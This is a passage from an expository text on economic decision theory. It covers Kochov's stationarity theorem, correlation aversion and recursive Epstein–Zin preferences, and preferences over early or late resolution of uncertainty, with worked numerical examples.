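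This leads to preference reversals. The exponential agent prefers a certain future worth 2.9 to the gamble. If both are delayed by a year and follow today's payoff of 1, the certain future gives 1 + 0.9 × 2.9 = 3.61 and the gamble gives 3.70, so the agent switches to the gamble. After a delay of ten years, the agent would choose the same gamble even over a certain future worth 4.

The two orders can also represent two dates for the toss. If the agent applies I when the coin lands, the time-first order gives the value of a toss today, and the states-first order gives the value of a toss next year, just before the future it determines. An agent who passes the test is indifferent between the two dates, but the exponential agent prefers the toss today.

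It therefore matters whether a stationarity axiom postpones the news along with the payoffs. The axiom in Kochov's draft postpones only the payoffs, while the one in the 2019 article postpones both, according to Bastianello and Faro. An exponential agent who works backwards from the last date would satisfy an axiom that postpones both. The test above and the theorem that follows from it use the version that postpones only the payoffs.

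### Which agents pass the test

Koopmans' axiom for streams without uncertainty allows φ to be any function that is continuous and rises with the worth of the future. One such function, φ(x, k) = √(x + k), fails the test when the agent uses expected utility. If the agent consumes 2 today and the future is worth 2 or 7 with equal odds, calculating time first gives the average of √4 and √9, which is 2.5, while calculating states first gives √6.5, or about 2.55. Kochov warns that many models in the tradition of Lucas and Stokey, who chose φ directly, are stationary for streams without uncertainty but not when combined with expected utility or maxmin.

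Kochov's main theorem describes every preference that does pass. Besides stationarity, it assumes continuity and *state independence*, under which the agent's tastes are the same in every state. The agent must also regard at least one event as truly open, in the sense that improving the payoffs makes the stream better both when the event happens and when it doesn't. Such an agent is stationary if and only if there are functions u, b and I such that

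- lifetime utility takes the Uzawa–Epstein form, with φ(x, k) = u(x) + b(x)k and b(x) between 0 and 1;
- adding a sure amount to an uncertain future raises its value by that amount, I(ξ + k) = I(ξ) + k;
- scaling an uncertain future by any of the agent's discount factors scales its value equally, I(b(x)ξ) = b(x)I(ξ).

If b varies with consumption, the last condition holds for every positive factor, not just for the discount factors, because b then takes every value in some interval. The condition also holds for products of these factors, which include every positive factor close enough to zero. Scaling back up extends it to the rest.

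φ has to be linear even though Kochov does not assume expected utility. In the proof, he considers futures that depend only on whether the open event happens, which turns the test into an equation between functions of two numbers. He then changes the scale of lifetime utility so that I satisfies the condition on adding sure amounts. Results by the mathematician Anders Lundberg imply that φ is now either a straight line in k or of the form (1/p) ln(u(x) + b(x)e^(pk)). In the second case, measuring lifetime utility by its exponential turns the curve into a straight line, so φ is linear on some scale in either case.

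The conditions on I are close to those that characterize maxmin. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that a certainty equivalent takes the maxmin form exactly when it satisfies the condition on adding, satisfies the condition on scaling for all positive factors, and never values an average of two equally good futures below either of them. Stationarity doesn't imply the last requirement, which expresses aversion to ambiguity. The Choquet integral therefore satisfies the conditions on I with any capacity, including those of agents who seek ambiguity. So does the Hurwicz criterion, which averages the lowest and the highest expected utility over a set of probabilities. The smooth criterion that Gierlinger and Gollier used for discount rates doesn't satisfy them, because it applies a concave function to expected utility, which makes the agent's caution depend either on the size of the stakes or on how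 well off the agent already is.

Kochov sees endogenous discounting with a single probability and constant discounting with maxmin as opposite departures from the standard model, with the other stationary preferences roughly in between. An agent can also have both a set of probabilities and a discount factor that changes with consumption.

### What choices reveal about b and about I

Only one value of b fits a person's choices, and choices among streams without uncertainty are enough to find it. If several combinations of b and I fitted the same choices, the theorem would be of little use for separating attitudes to time from attitudes to uncertainty.

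Suppose that two Uzawa–Epstein formulas, one with u and b and the other with û and b̂, rank all certain streams in the same way. There must then be an increasing function f that converts lifetime utility on the first scale into lifetime utility on the second. If the future is worth a on the first scale, putting x in front gives

f(u(x) + b(x)a) = û(x) + b̂(x)f(a).

Differentiating with respect to a gives b(x)f′(u(x) + b(x)a) = b̂(x)f′(a). If a is the value of consuming x forever, adding another x at the start leaves the stream unchanged, so u(x) + b(x)a = a and the equation becomes b(x)f′(a) = b̂(x)f′(a). Since f′(a) is not zero, b(x) = b̂(x). Most of Kochov's proof shows that f is differentiable and that f′ is never zero. With the discount factors equal, the derivative of f is the same everywhere, so the two scales can differ only in their unit and zero point. Epstein's earlier proof that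 choices determine b relied on expected utility and on choices between uncertain streams.

Identifying I is harder because the shape of a certainty equivalent depends on the scale of utility. Suppose an expected-utility agent gives heads a probability of one half, and so finds a bet that yields a lifetime utility of 10 on heads and 0 on tails as good as a sure 5. If an observer records the square of lifetime utility instead, the bet yields 100 or 0 and is as good as a sure 25, so the observer would infer a probability of only one quarter for heads. If the bet yielded 10 or 5 on the original scale, the same observer would infer 0.42. The agent's belief therefore can't be read from I on the squared scale. Using only scales on which φ is linear prevents this problem. Kochov, building on Epstein's argument, shows that no wider family of scales works if its members may differ only in unit and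 zero point, and if this must remain true when a payoff is added in front.

With these scales, I is unique whenever b varies with consumption. If b is constant, I can still depend on the unit of utility, since stationarity then guarantees only that I scales proportionally when utilities are multiplied by β or its powers. Suppose an agent values a gamble on the open event at its worse outcome plus a weight times the gap between the outcomes. With β = 0.9, stationarity allows the weight to vary between 0.395 and 0.405 with the size of the gap, as long as any gap gets the same weight as one 10 percent smaller. Doubling the unit of utility would then change the weight attached to a gap of 10. Kochov calls the standard model of time preference "a strait jacket" for finding out beliefs.

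The ambiguity is small when β is close to 1. If the weight is 0.4 for one gap, monotonicity and scaling by 0.9 keep it between 0.375 and about 0.43 for all other gaps, because if it changed faster, raising one of the outcomes would make the gamble worse. Kochov removes the remaining ambiguity with an axiom about hedging. The axiom makes I a maxmin certainty equivalent, which scales with every positive factor, and its set of probabilities is then unique even if b is constant.

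Kochov calls I the agent's beliefs and U the agent's tastes, though he concedes that the first label is loose. Someone who considers all probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 may know very little about the event, or may know more but be very cautious about what remains unknown. The theorem does not separate knowledge from caution within I.

In *A separation result for stationary preferences*, Kochov (2017) proves that for any finite group of agents with different stationary preferences over consumption streams, there is a single set of options from which each agent would choose a different unique best option. "Separation" here means that one choice per agent is enough to tell the agents apart. The result doesn't separate any one agent's attitude to time from that agent's attitude to uncertainty.

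### Risk aversion stays tied to smoothing over time

If an agent knows the probabilities and maximises expected utility, the certainty equivalent is the ordinary expected value. This passes the test only if φ is linear, so the separation requires the agent to be neutral towards risk in lifetime utility.

The uniqueness result makes the restriction stronger. Choices among riskless streams determine lifetime utility except for its unit and zero point, and neither affects how averages of lifetime utility rank. Two stationary agents who rank riskless streams the same way and agree on the probabilities must therefore rank all uncertain streams the same way, so neither can be more risk averse than the other.

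Suppose an agent's choices between riskless consumption streams reveal u(c) = √c and a constant β. A single coin toss decides whether this agent consumes 16 forever or nothing forever. The average of √16 and 0 is 2, or √4, so the agent must find the gamble as good as consuming a steady 4. A more cautious person with the same preference for smooth consumption might accept a steady 2 instead of the gamble. Describing that person requires applying a concave function to lifetime utility, as with the exponential agent, and giving up stationarity.

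Stanca explains that recursive utility separates risk aversion from the taste for smoothing over time by applying a separate function to risk in future utility. Unless that function is linear, the agent fails the test. Many models of this kind also fail an even more basic requirement, monotonicity across states, which state independence and stationarity together imply. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) shows that monotone recursive preferences include the Uzawa–Epstein and exponential models but exclude several of the best-known forms, proposed by Epstein and Zin in 1989 and by Weil in 1990.

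Ambiguity is different because it enters through the set of probabilities, which can widen or narrow without changing u or b. Two stationary agents who rank deterministic streams the same way would therefore pay the same amount to avoid a fair coin toss, but may pay different amounts to avoid an ambiguous bet.

### Why stationarity under uncertainty implies impatience

Koopmans wanted to know whether stationarity implies that people are impatient, meaning that they prefer to get the better of two outcomes first. His *Impatience* axiom requires that if repeating a forever is better than repeating b forever, then a followed by b is better than b followed by a, whatever comes afterwards. Here a and b may be single payoffs or blocks of payoffs of equal length.

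For certain streams, stationarity alone doesn't guarantee that the agent prefers to have the better outcome first. Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson showed in 1964 that this preference holds if the value of the future that follows lies between the values of consuming a forever and consuming b forever, but that the general axiom usually fails. The two consumption levels used before can provide an exception. Let φ(x\*, k) = 1 + 0.90k as before, and let φ(x, k) = 0.95k up to k = 18, with each further unit of k adding only 0.2. Consuming x\* forever is still worth 10, and consuming x forever is still worth 0. Now suppose that a third, better level of consumption makes the future that follows worth 20. Having x\* first and then x gives 1 + 0.90 × 17.5 = 16.75, while having x first and then x\* gives 17.3. The agent postpones the better payoff because x reduces a very good future less when x comes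 earlier.

The Uzawa–Epstein form makes this impossible. If a future worth k follows, the value of x\* and then x is u(x\*) + b(x\*)u(x) + b(x\*)b(x)k. The reverse order gives u(x) + b(x)u(x\*) + b(x)b(x\*)k. The last terms are equal, so the difference is

u(x\*)(1 − b(x)) − u(x)(1 − b(x\*)).

Dividing by (1 − b(x))(1 − b(x\*)), which is positive, gives u(x\*)/(1 − b(x\*)) − u(x)/(1 − b(x)), the value of x\* forever minus the value of x forever. The agent therefore prefers to have x\* first exactly when x\* forever is better than x forever. The same calculation works for blocks, since each block adds a fixed amount of utility and multiplies everything after it by a fixed weight. With the usual numbers, b(x\*) = 0.90 and b(x) = 0.95, having x\* first is worth 0.05 more for any k.

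Stationarity under uncertainty implies this form, so it also implies impatience. Epstein had already drawn this conclusion for expected utility and saw it as a demonstration of the common view that uncertainty about the future contributes to impatience. Kochov considers his own result a much stronger demonstration, because it doesn't rely on expected utility.

The theorem rules out being stationary towards every uncertain stream while wanting to postpone the better of two outcomes. Someone who wants to postpone it, perhaps to have something to look forward to, must therefore violate one of the axioms. The theorem doesn't imply that people become more impatient when the future becomes riskier, and b has the same value whether or not the agent faces risk.

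### Not knowing when a refund will come

The k terms cancelled because b(x\*)b(x) is the same in either order. Reordering two payoffs changes the utility they bring but not the weight on what follows. So when the agent knows which payoffs are coming but not their order, the weight on later dates is the same in every state. Kochov uses this to remove the effect of endogenous discounting from the demand for hedges.

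His example is a person who expects a tax refund but doesn't know when it will arrive. Suppose the refund comes once in every two-year period, early or late, and the person consumes x\* in the year of the refund and x in the other year. An early refund gives 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 1 over the two years, and a late one gives 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Either way, everything afterwards has a weight of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

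One uncertain event, such as a court ruling on the tax office's procedures, settles the date for two such periods. Under one arrangement, the refund is early in both periods or late in both. Under the other, the order is reversed in the second period, so that the person gets one early refund and one late refund however the court rules. Leaving out the future after these four years, which is the same in all cases, the values are:

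| Arrangement | First refund early | First refund late | Expected utility, even odds | Maxmin, probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order in both periods | 1.855 | 1.762 | 1.809 | 1.799 |
| Order reversed in the second period | 1.812 | 1.805 | 1.809 | 1.808 |

The expected-utility agent is exactly indifferent, although b falls as consumption rises. With the same discount factors, a hedge against the level of consumption was worth 0.0125 to such an agent. The maxmin agent prefers to reverse the order, for the same reason the cautious manager preferred solar.

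Kochov's *Intertemporal Hedging* axiom for this setting is a general version of the comparison. Let h be a stream that repeats the same block of payoffs forever, in an order that depends on the state, and let g be any stream that is no better than h. The axiom requires that one block of h followed by g be at least as good as g. Write B for the weight that a block puts on everything after it, which is the same in every order. By the adding and scaling conditions, the first block on its own is worth (1 − B)V(h). An agent with expected utility therefore values the combination at

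(1 − B)V(h) + B·V(g),

which lies between the values of h and g. If h and g are equally good, the combination is exactly as good as either, and there is no gain from hedging. For a maxmin agent, the combination is worth at least this much, and often more, because the worst probability for the block need not be the worst one for g.

Kochov's theorem includes the converse. A stationary agent satisfies the axiom if and only if it has Uzawa–Epstein utility and a maxmin certainty equivalent. The draft leaves out the last part of the proof, but Bommier and colleagues also derive maxmin beliefs from their analysis of ambiguity aversion. They identify a form of correlation over time that only ambiguity-averse agents dislike.

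A preference for reversing the order of the refunds implies ambiguity aversion only if the agent is stationary. The exponential agent knows that the odds are even but also has this preference, because reversing the order makes lifetime utility vary between 1.805 and 1.812 instead of between 1.762 and 1.855. One would therefore have to check that a person is stationary before inferring ambiguity aversion, for instance by seeing whether they accept the same gambles when the payoffs are a few years further off. Kochov also treats any departure from expected utility as evidence of ambiguity. As he notes, some maxmin agents behave as if they had a single probability but weighted it pessimistically, and a stricter definition of ambiguity aversion would exclude them.

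Kochov accepts that the test can be called "narrow in scope". Real uncertainty is seldom about the order of payoffs alone, and he expects that in most applications it would affect both the timing and the level of consumption. The refund is an imperfect example, since a person with savings can spend the money before it arrives and lose only the interest. The preference may also be hard to detect. Reversing the order adds less than half a percent to the maxmin agent's utility over the four years, because the order matters only to the extent that the agent is impatient.

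Kochov accepts this narrowness as a consequence of letting the discount factor vary. If we assume that utility adds up over time, a stationary agent's strict preference for any temporal hedge again counts as evidence of ambiguity aversion. His test still has practical advantages over some definitions of ambiguity aversion that don't involve time. Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition needs events with known probabilities for comparison, and another, by Ghirardato and colleagues, requires the experimenter to find the sure equivalents of a series of bets beforehand. The refund comparison needs neither, and it works even when the payoffs are indivisible and no sure equivalent exists.

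## Do agents who know the probabilities value hedges across time?

Agents who know the probabilities and have a constant discount factor can still value a temporal hedge if they dislike risk in lifetime utility. Kochov's theorem rules out this dislike for agents whose ranking of options stays the same when the payoffs are delayed but the news about them is not. Many economists have dropped this form of stationarity, partly so that they can vary an agent's risk aversion without changing the agent's taste for smooth consumption.

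### Correlation aversion

Theorists studied this dislike in choices among goods with several attributes before they applied it to time. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, trace it to Keeney's work in the early 1970s on risk attitudes over two or more attributes. Richard stated the main results in 1975 under the name *multivariate risk aversion*, and Epstein and Tanny precisely defined *correlation aversion* in 1980. When the attributes are payoffs at two dates, correlation aversion is a preference for temporal hedging.

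Suppose X is better than x at the first date and Y is better than y at the second. A fair coin decides between the outcomes of two lotteries:

- The correlated lottery gives X and then Y, or x and then y.
- The hedged lottery gives X and then y, or x and then Y.

Both lotteries have even odds at each date. An agent is correlation averse if, for all such payoffs, it would rather be lucky at exactly one date than gamble on being lucky at both or neither.

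One way to produce this preference is to apply an increasing, concave function G to lifetime utility before averaging over states:

V = E[ G( Σₜ βᵗ u(cₜ) ) ].

Let the good payoffs have a period utility of 1 and the bad ones 0, and let β = 0.9 and G be the square root. With the first payoff today and the second a year later, the lotteries score as follows:

| Lottery | Lifetime utility | Average lifetime utility | Average of its square root |
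|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 1 or 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.974 |
| Correlated | 1.9 or 0 | 0.95 | 0.689 |

Squaring each lottery's score gives the sure lifetime utility that the agent finds equally good, which is 0.949 for the hedged lottery and 0.475 for the correlated one. The hedge doubles this value even though both lotteries have the same average lifetime utility. The agent with endogenous discounting, by contrast, valued the hedge because it raised the average.

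The argument works for any concave G. A good outcome at the second date adds the same amount to lifetime utility whatever happened at the first, but that amount raises G by more when lifetime utility is otherwise low. The hedged lottery provides the good second outcome after a bad first one.

### What G does to nearby and distant risks

G also changes the agent's attitude to risk at a single date, by an amount that depends on how far away the date is. Andersen and colleagues take u(c) = c^(1−r)/(1−r) and G(x) = x^(1−η)/(1−η), with r and η below 1. Relative risk aversion towards a payoff at date t is then

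r + η(1 − r)sₜ,

where sₜ is the share of lifetime utility that comes from date t. In the standard model, η is 0 and only r remains. With a positive η, the agent is more averse to risks at dates that contribute a large share of lifetime utility, and discounting makes that share smaller for later dates.

If r and η are both 0.5, β is 0.9, and the agent consumes equal amounts today and in ten years, today's share of discounted utility is 74 percent. Relative risk aversion is then 0.69 for a risk today and 0.56 for the same risk in ten years. The agent's willingness to move sure consumption between the dates still depends only on r.

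Because G applies to all of lifetime utility, including the part that has already passed, this approach awkwardly makes the agent's choices about future risk depend on past utility. Suppose the agent whose G is the square root faces a coin toss that gives a utility of 1 or 0 at the second date. The agent finds the toss as good as a sure utility of 0.25 if the first date gave a utility of 0, and as good as 0.46 if it gave a utility of 1. The agent would therefore prefer a sure 0.4 to the toss in the first case, but prefer the toss in the second.

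An agent who forgot the past and treated each date as the beginning of time would not always follow its plans. If it expected a good first year, it would plan to take the gamble but later choose the sure 0.4. In *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, Chew and Epstein (1990) exclude concave functions of lifetime utility because these functions violate stationarity. Traeger attributes the strange time dependence of some rules in control theory to the same defect.

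### Recursive utility

*Recursive utility* avoids this problem by applying the concave function only to the future. In the version that builds on work by Kreps and Porteus in 1978, the value at date t is

Vₜ = u(cₜ) + β φ⁻¹( E[ φ(Vₜ₊₁) ] ),

where φ is an increasing function. The agent works backwards from the last date. At each step, the agent uses φ to replace uncertain future utility with its certainty equivalent, discounts that, and adds the utility of current consumption. Past consumption no longer appears in the formula, and an agent who makes a plan at one date will want to carry it out at the next.

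If φ is linear, this is the standard model. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes risk in future utility and values temporal hedges. In the comparison above, one toss settles both dates in either lottery, so both lotteries give the agent the same information at the same time. If the toss takes place just before the first payoff, φ plays exactly the same role as G. Stanca proves that an agent with recursive utility always weakly prefers the hedged lottery if and only if φ is concave.

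The most widely used version is the *Epstein–Zin* form, which one can write as

Uₜ = [ (1 − β)cₜ^ρ + β( E[Uₜ₊₁^α] )^(ρ/α) ]^(1/ρ).

The factor 1 − β and the outer power only rescale U so that it is measured in units of consumption. Relative risk aversion is 1 − α. The *elasticity of intertemporal substitution* is 1/(1 − ρ), and it measures how readily the agent shifts sure consumption between dates. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent rise in the gross return on saving raises the ratio of later to earlier consumption by about 2 percent.

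In the standard model, α = ρ, so relative risk aversion is always the inverse of the elasticity. If people seem reluctant to shift consumption between dates, with an elasticity of 0.1, the model implies that their relative risk aversion is 10. Andersen and colleagues call the levels of risk aversion that economists inferred this way absurdly high.

In the standard model with u(c) = √c, the earlier gamble, an even chance of consuming 16 forever or nothing forever, is as good as a steady 4. In the Epstein–Zin form, setting ρ = ½ keeps the same taste for smoothing while α can vary. The gamble is then as good as a steady 16 × (½)^(1/α), which is 4 if α = ½ and 2 if α = ⅓. Agents with these two values of α make the same choices when nothing is uncertain.

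Recursive utility does not completely separate risk aversion from the taste for smoothing, because α and ρ together also determine how much the agent likes early news. Kubler and colleagues compare it with a model by Selden and Stux that separates the two completely and makes the agent indifferent to the timing of news. That model replaces uncertain consumption at each date with its certainty equivalent ĉₜ and values the stream by Σₜ βᵗu(ĉₜ). But each ĉₜ depends only on the probabilities at its own date, so temporal hedges again have no value. Separating the two attitudes therefore does not create a demand for hedges unless the agent also cares about risk in the combined utility of several dates. Outside special cases, agents in the Selden–Stux model also change their plans as time passes.

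### Better in every state, but worse before the toss

Many Epstein–Zin agents violate monotonicity, so they may choose a stream that is worse in every state. Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand (2016), in *A Bird in the Hand is Worth Two in the Grave*, give an example with ρ = ½, α = −½ and no discounting. An agent consumes a sure amount today, and a coin toss determines consumption tomorrow:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
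|---|---|---|
| Consumption today | 4 | 2 |
| Consumption tomorrow after tails | 1 | 2.5 |
| Consumption tomorrow after heads | 7 | 9 |
| Lifetime utility after tails | 3.000 | 2.995 |
| Lifetime utility after heads | 4.646 | 4.414 |
| Value before the toss | 3.451 | 3.485 |

Plan A is better than plan B whether the coin lands heads or tails, but the agent chooses B. Someone who knew how the coin landed could advise the agent to switch to A without revealing the result.

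To see where such violations come from, suppose an agent gives up βk units of utility today and gets k more tomorrow in every state. Lifetime utility is unchanged in every state, so a monotone agent must be indifferent. With a constant β, this requires the certainty equivalent of future utility to rise by exactly k. Only a straight-line φ or the exponential φ(x) = −e^(−x/θ) guarantees this.

The Epstein–Zin φ is a power function, which makes the agent less cautious about a gamble of a given size when future utility is higher. Adding k to future utility then raises its certainty equivalent by more than k, so the agent gains by moving utility from the certain present to the uncertain future, as plan B does.

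Bommier and Le Grand (2014), in *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion*, show that the only monotone and stationary preferences of the Kreps–Porteus type are Uzawa's and the exponential ones, which economists call *risk-sensitive*. Stationarity here means that preferences stay the same when the payoffs and the news about them shift in time together. In 2017, Bommier and colleagues extended the analysis to all recursive preferences over risky streams, without assuming expected utility at each step. In the Supplement to *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, they prove that, on a suitable scale of utility, adding a sure amount to every outcome of a gamble must raise its certainty equivalent by that amount, which is the earlier condition with k.

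The violation can affect saving. Suppose an agent would save more if they knew income would be low than if they knew it would be high. Without knowing which, a monotone agent saves an amount between the two, but an Epstein–Zin agent may save more than either, even though saving less would give higher lifetime utility whatever the income. In *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, Bommier and Le Grand (2019) prove that under monotone recursive preferences, greater risk aversion always increases saving when income is uncertain and interest rates are known, even if the agent may be unable to borrow.

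Monotonicity is also connected to the discount factor. Exponential agents prefer an early toss only because discounting shrinks the gamble, so they don't care about the timing when β = 1. Traeger argues that a rational agent would never pay for news that cannot affect any decision. He finds that an agent who meets this requirement, is averse to risk in lifetime utility and evaluates risks the same way at every date must have β = 1. Such an agent still gives less weight to the future when it is more uncertain, but not because of impatience. The result relies on a finite horizon, since an infinite sum of undiscounted utilities need not converge. Anyone who considers a taste for early news reasonable can keep β below 1.

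### The defence of Epstein–Zin preferences

The main defence is that requiring both monotonicity and consistent planning leaves little room for other attitudes to risk. Chew and Epstein assume a strong version of monotonicity, in which only the odds of each lifetime utility matter. They also assume additive utility for risk-free consumption streams and *homotheticity*, which means that scaling all consumption up or down never changes a ranking. If plans must also remain consistent over time, only the standard model meets all these conditions. Epstein and Zin kept consistent planning rather than monotonicity. Chew and Epstein explored the opposite choice, and knew of no evidence that directly favoured either.

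Exponential preferences satisfy the weaker form of monotonicity, but they are not homothetic. With θ = 5, an even chance of a future utility of 10 or 0 is worth 28 percent of the prize, while an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 48 percent. Agents with these preferences therefore react differently to proportionally equal risks as they grow richer, which complicates models of growing economies. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, raise a related objection for ambiguity. Monotonicity across states and recursive utility together imply that an agent's aversion to a gamble of a given size stays constant as utility rises, which conflicts with experimental findings. They propose a weaker requirement, state-time monotonicity, that compares streams across both states and dates. Plan A does not dominate plan B in this sense, because it gives more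 today but less tomorrow.

The argument from homotheticity is weaker once agents can die. In the usual homothetic Epstein–Zin form without bequests, an agent with relative risk aversion above 1 is worse off when the chance of survival rises. Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand therefore give up homotheticity in their life-cycle model of saving, calibrated to the United States. With that change, Epstein–Zin and exponential agents save and invest in similar ways, and the Epstein–Zin violation of monotonicity has little effect. This suggests that the choice between Epstein–Zin and exponential preferences matters less in practice than in theory, at least for saving under these risks.

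### Persistence removes hedges but brings news

Most real risks fall somewhere between perfect correlation over time and perfect hedging. A more common question is whether bad years tend to follow bad years or each year is independent. If bad years do cluster, the two opposing effects are the same as with a single toss for all dates. There is less room for hedging, but agents learn sooner about later years.

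Stanca measures persistence by starting with independent draws and shifting probability so that consumption at the second date is more likely to match consumption at the first. He proves that each such shift makes first-date consumption more informative about the second date in David Blackwell's sense, meaning that one can reproduce the less informative signal by adding noise to the more informative one. Stanca's axiom of correlation aversion requires that the agent nevertheless like independent draws best and like a stream less as persistence increases.

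An example without discounting separates the two effects. An agent gets 10 or 1 with even odds at each of two dates, and period utility equals consumption. The table gives the sure total that the agent finds as good as each arrangement, for two different concave functions φ:

| Arrangement | φ(x) = √x | φ(x) = √(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One toss for both dates | 8.66 | 8.18 |
| Two separate tosses, both at the first date | 9.80 | 9.53 |
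| A fresh toss at each date | 9.29 | 8.03 |

Going from one toss to two lets the agent hedge without delaying any news. This is worth about 1.1 with the first φ and 1.35 with the second. Moving the second toss to the second date then reduces the value by about 0.5 with the first φ and 1.5 with the second. The agent with φ(x) = √x therefore prefers a fresh toss at each date to a single toss, and would give up 6.7 percent of consumption to get it. The agent with φ(x) = √(x − 1) prefers the single toss, even though this agent is also risk averse and values hedges.

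Stanca's theorem applies when φ is smooth and makes the agent like early news for every value of β. Every agent with this φ is then correlation averse, whatever their u and β, if and only if φ is concave and *relative risk aversion* towards future utility, R(x) = −xφ″(x)/φ′(x), never falls as x rises. For √x, R is always ½. For √(x − 1), R falls from 1 at x = 2 to 0.53 at x = 20, so the theorem does not guarantee correlation aversion.

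The condition limits how much the agent can value early news. After an early toss, the agent judges the second payoff together with utility from the first date, where φ implies less caution about a gamble of a given size. The agent judges the second payoff alone after a late toss, close to the point where √(x − 1) implies the most caution. Learning early is therefore more valuable the faster caution declines as utility rises. If R never falls, doubling utility can at most halve the agent's aversion to a gamble of a given size. The Epstein–Zin form reaches this limit exactly, while exponential agents are equally cautious at every level of utility.

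Stanca also connects correlation aversion with doubts about probabilities. If R rises at a constant or increasing rate, or stays constant, one can write recursive utility as

Vₜ = u(cₜ) + β min_Q { E_Q[Vₜ₊₁] + cost of Q },

where Q is any alternative to the stated odds and its cost increases with the distance from them. For an exponential agent with θ = 5 who faces an even chance of 10 or 0, the minimising Q gives the good outcome a probability of only 12 percent. Expected utility is then 1.19, and the cost of 1.64 brings the value back to the exponential certainty equivalent of 2.83. An agent who fully accepts the stated odds can thus make the same choices as one who fears that they are wrong.

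### The price of persistent risk

The theorem helps to explain why investors might demand a high return on shares. Shares are a poor hedge within a date because they tend to do well in booms and badly in recessions, but under standard preferences this is not enough to explain their high average return over bonds. If growth is persistent, a fall in share prices also signals weak growth ahead. Correlation-averse investors dislike this combination, so they require a higher return. Stanca concludes that Epstein–Zin investors demand this extra return even though they like the early information that shares provide.

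The *long-run risk* model of Bansal and Yaron (2004) relies on such persistence. Monthly consumption growth has a small component, 97.9 percent of which carries over to the next month. The shocks to this component are 4.4 percent as large as the ordinary shocks to growth. But with a monthly β of 0.998, each of these smaller shocks affects lifetime utility about 44 times as much as it would if it lasted a single month.

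Stanca calculates the share of consumption an Epstein–Zin investor would give up to remove all this persistence. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the share is 30 percent if relative risk aversion is 7.5 and about 40 percent if it is 10. The 30 percent figure barely changes when the growth process without persistence is given the same long-run volatility, so the investor would give up consumption to avoid persistence rather than volatility.

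Persistence can also affect how progressive taxes should be. In a model where families pass on human capital and cannot fully insure against bad luck, Stanca computes the rate of tax progressivity that maximises long-run welfare. As the persistence of innate ability between generations rises from 0 to 0.6, this rate rises only from 33 to 35 percent under standard preferences. With Epstein–Zin preferences and a relative risk aversion of 10, it rises from 45 to 52 percent, because redistribution makes low consumption less likely to persist within a family.

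These large effects depend on high risk aversion. Stanca finds that when the elasticity is 1, a relative risk aversion close to 1 fits laboratory choices between correlated and independent payoffs. An investor with that risk aversion would pay only about 0.2 percent to remove the persistence. In the Epstein–Zin form, greater risk aversion also strengthens the preference for early news, which offsets some of the dislike of persistence. Stanca therefore proposes adding a positive constant to future utility before applying the power function. With a large enough constant, an agent can be very averse to risk without placing much value on early news.

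## When is it better to learn the outcome early, and when late?

Early news about income helps an agent plan, so almost anyone would want it. Some agents would also pay for early news that can't change anything they do. Most recursive models include this preference, and it can be surprisingly strong in them. Some ambiguity-averse agents instead prefer to get such news late.

### News that helps with planning

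Suppose an agent with standard preferences has 200 in savings and will earn either 200 or nothing next year, with equal odds. Period utility is the logarithm of consumption, and there is no interest or discounting. If the agent learns next year's income now, it spends 200 in each year after good news and 100 in each year after bad news. If it has to wait, it does best to spend 122 this year, leaving 278 or 78 for next year. The agent would give up 5.2 percent of its savings and income to find out now.

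All of this gain comes from adjusting this year's spending, so the early news would be worth nothing to the agent if a contract fixed that spending at 122. The prospect of news can also affect what an agent does before the news arrives. Epstein (1980) studied this effect for an expected-utility agent who makes decisions at three dates and learns something before the second.

To isolate the preference for early news, one has to hold consumption fixed at every date and in every state, and change only the date of the news.

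### Temporal lotteries

An ordinary lottery over streams lists the possible streams and their odds. A *temporal lottery* also specifies when the agent learns each part of the outcome. It can be drawn as a tree in which the agent consumes something at each date and chance then picks a branch, which is itself a temporal lottery starting one date later. If a coin decides consumption at date 2, tossing it at date 1 gives every stream the same odds as tossing it at date 2, but the trees are different.

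*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for agents who care about this difference. No single utility function over streams can describe such agents, because its expected value would be the same for both trees. The recursive formula can describe them because it replaces uncertain future utility with its certainty equivalent at the date when the uncertainty ends.

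Let φ be the logarithm and β = 0.9. Utility will be 1 at the next date and either 4 or 1 at the date after, depending on a fair coin. With this φ, the certainty equivalent of an even gamble is the square root of the product of its two outcomes.

- If the toss comes just before the next date, utility from that date on is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 or 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The certainty equivalent is √(4.6 × 1.9) = 2.96.
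- If the toss comes one date later, the certainty equivalent of 4 or 1 is 2, and the total is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.80.

The agent prefers the early toss, even though it cannot act on the result. As with the separate tosses compared earlier, an early toss lets the agent judge the gamble together with a sure utility of 1, and this makes the agent less cautious. If utility at the next date were 0, both tosses would be worth 1.80.

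The same agent can prefer to learn late. Suppose that utility is −1 at the next date, perhaps because of a painful operation, and that a coin toss decides whether it is 4 or 2 at the date after. The early toss is worth √(2.6 × 0.8) = 1.44, and the late one is worth −1 + 0.9 × √8 = 1.55. An agent that learns early faces the gamble when it has less, which makes it more cautious.

These cases follow from a general condition. Let A(x) = −φ″(x)/φ′(x), which measures how cautious the agent is about a gamble of fixed size when utility is x. With a late toss, the agent applies φ to future utility z, so its caution is A(z). With an early toss, it applies φ to u + βz, where u is the sure utility at the next date. As a function of z, this has caution βA(u + βz). The agent therefore always weakly prefers early news if

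βA(u + βz) ≤ A(z)

for all possible u and z, and always weakly prefers late news if the inequality is reversed. Discounting favors early news because it shrinks the gamble. The sure utility can work in either direction, depending on whether it makes the agent more or less cautious.

*Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) gives this condition for a slightly different scaling of utility. Zuercher managed maintenance for a bus fleet, and the economist John Rust modeled his decisions about when to replace engines. Replacing an engine costs money now but resolves the uncertainty about engine failure sooner, so a manager who dislikes waiting for news has an extra reason to replace engines early. The paper suggests that a preference for early news may be more reasonable when the uncertainty concerns positive consumption levels, and that people may want to avoid early news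 when payoffs can be very negative.

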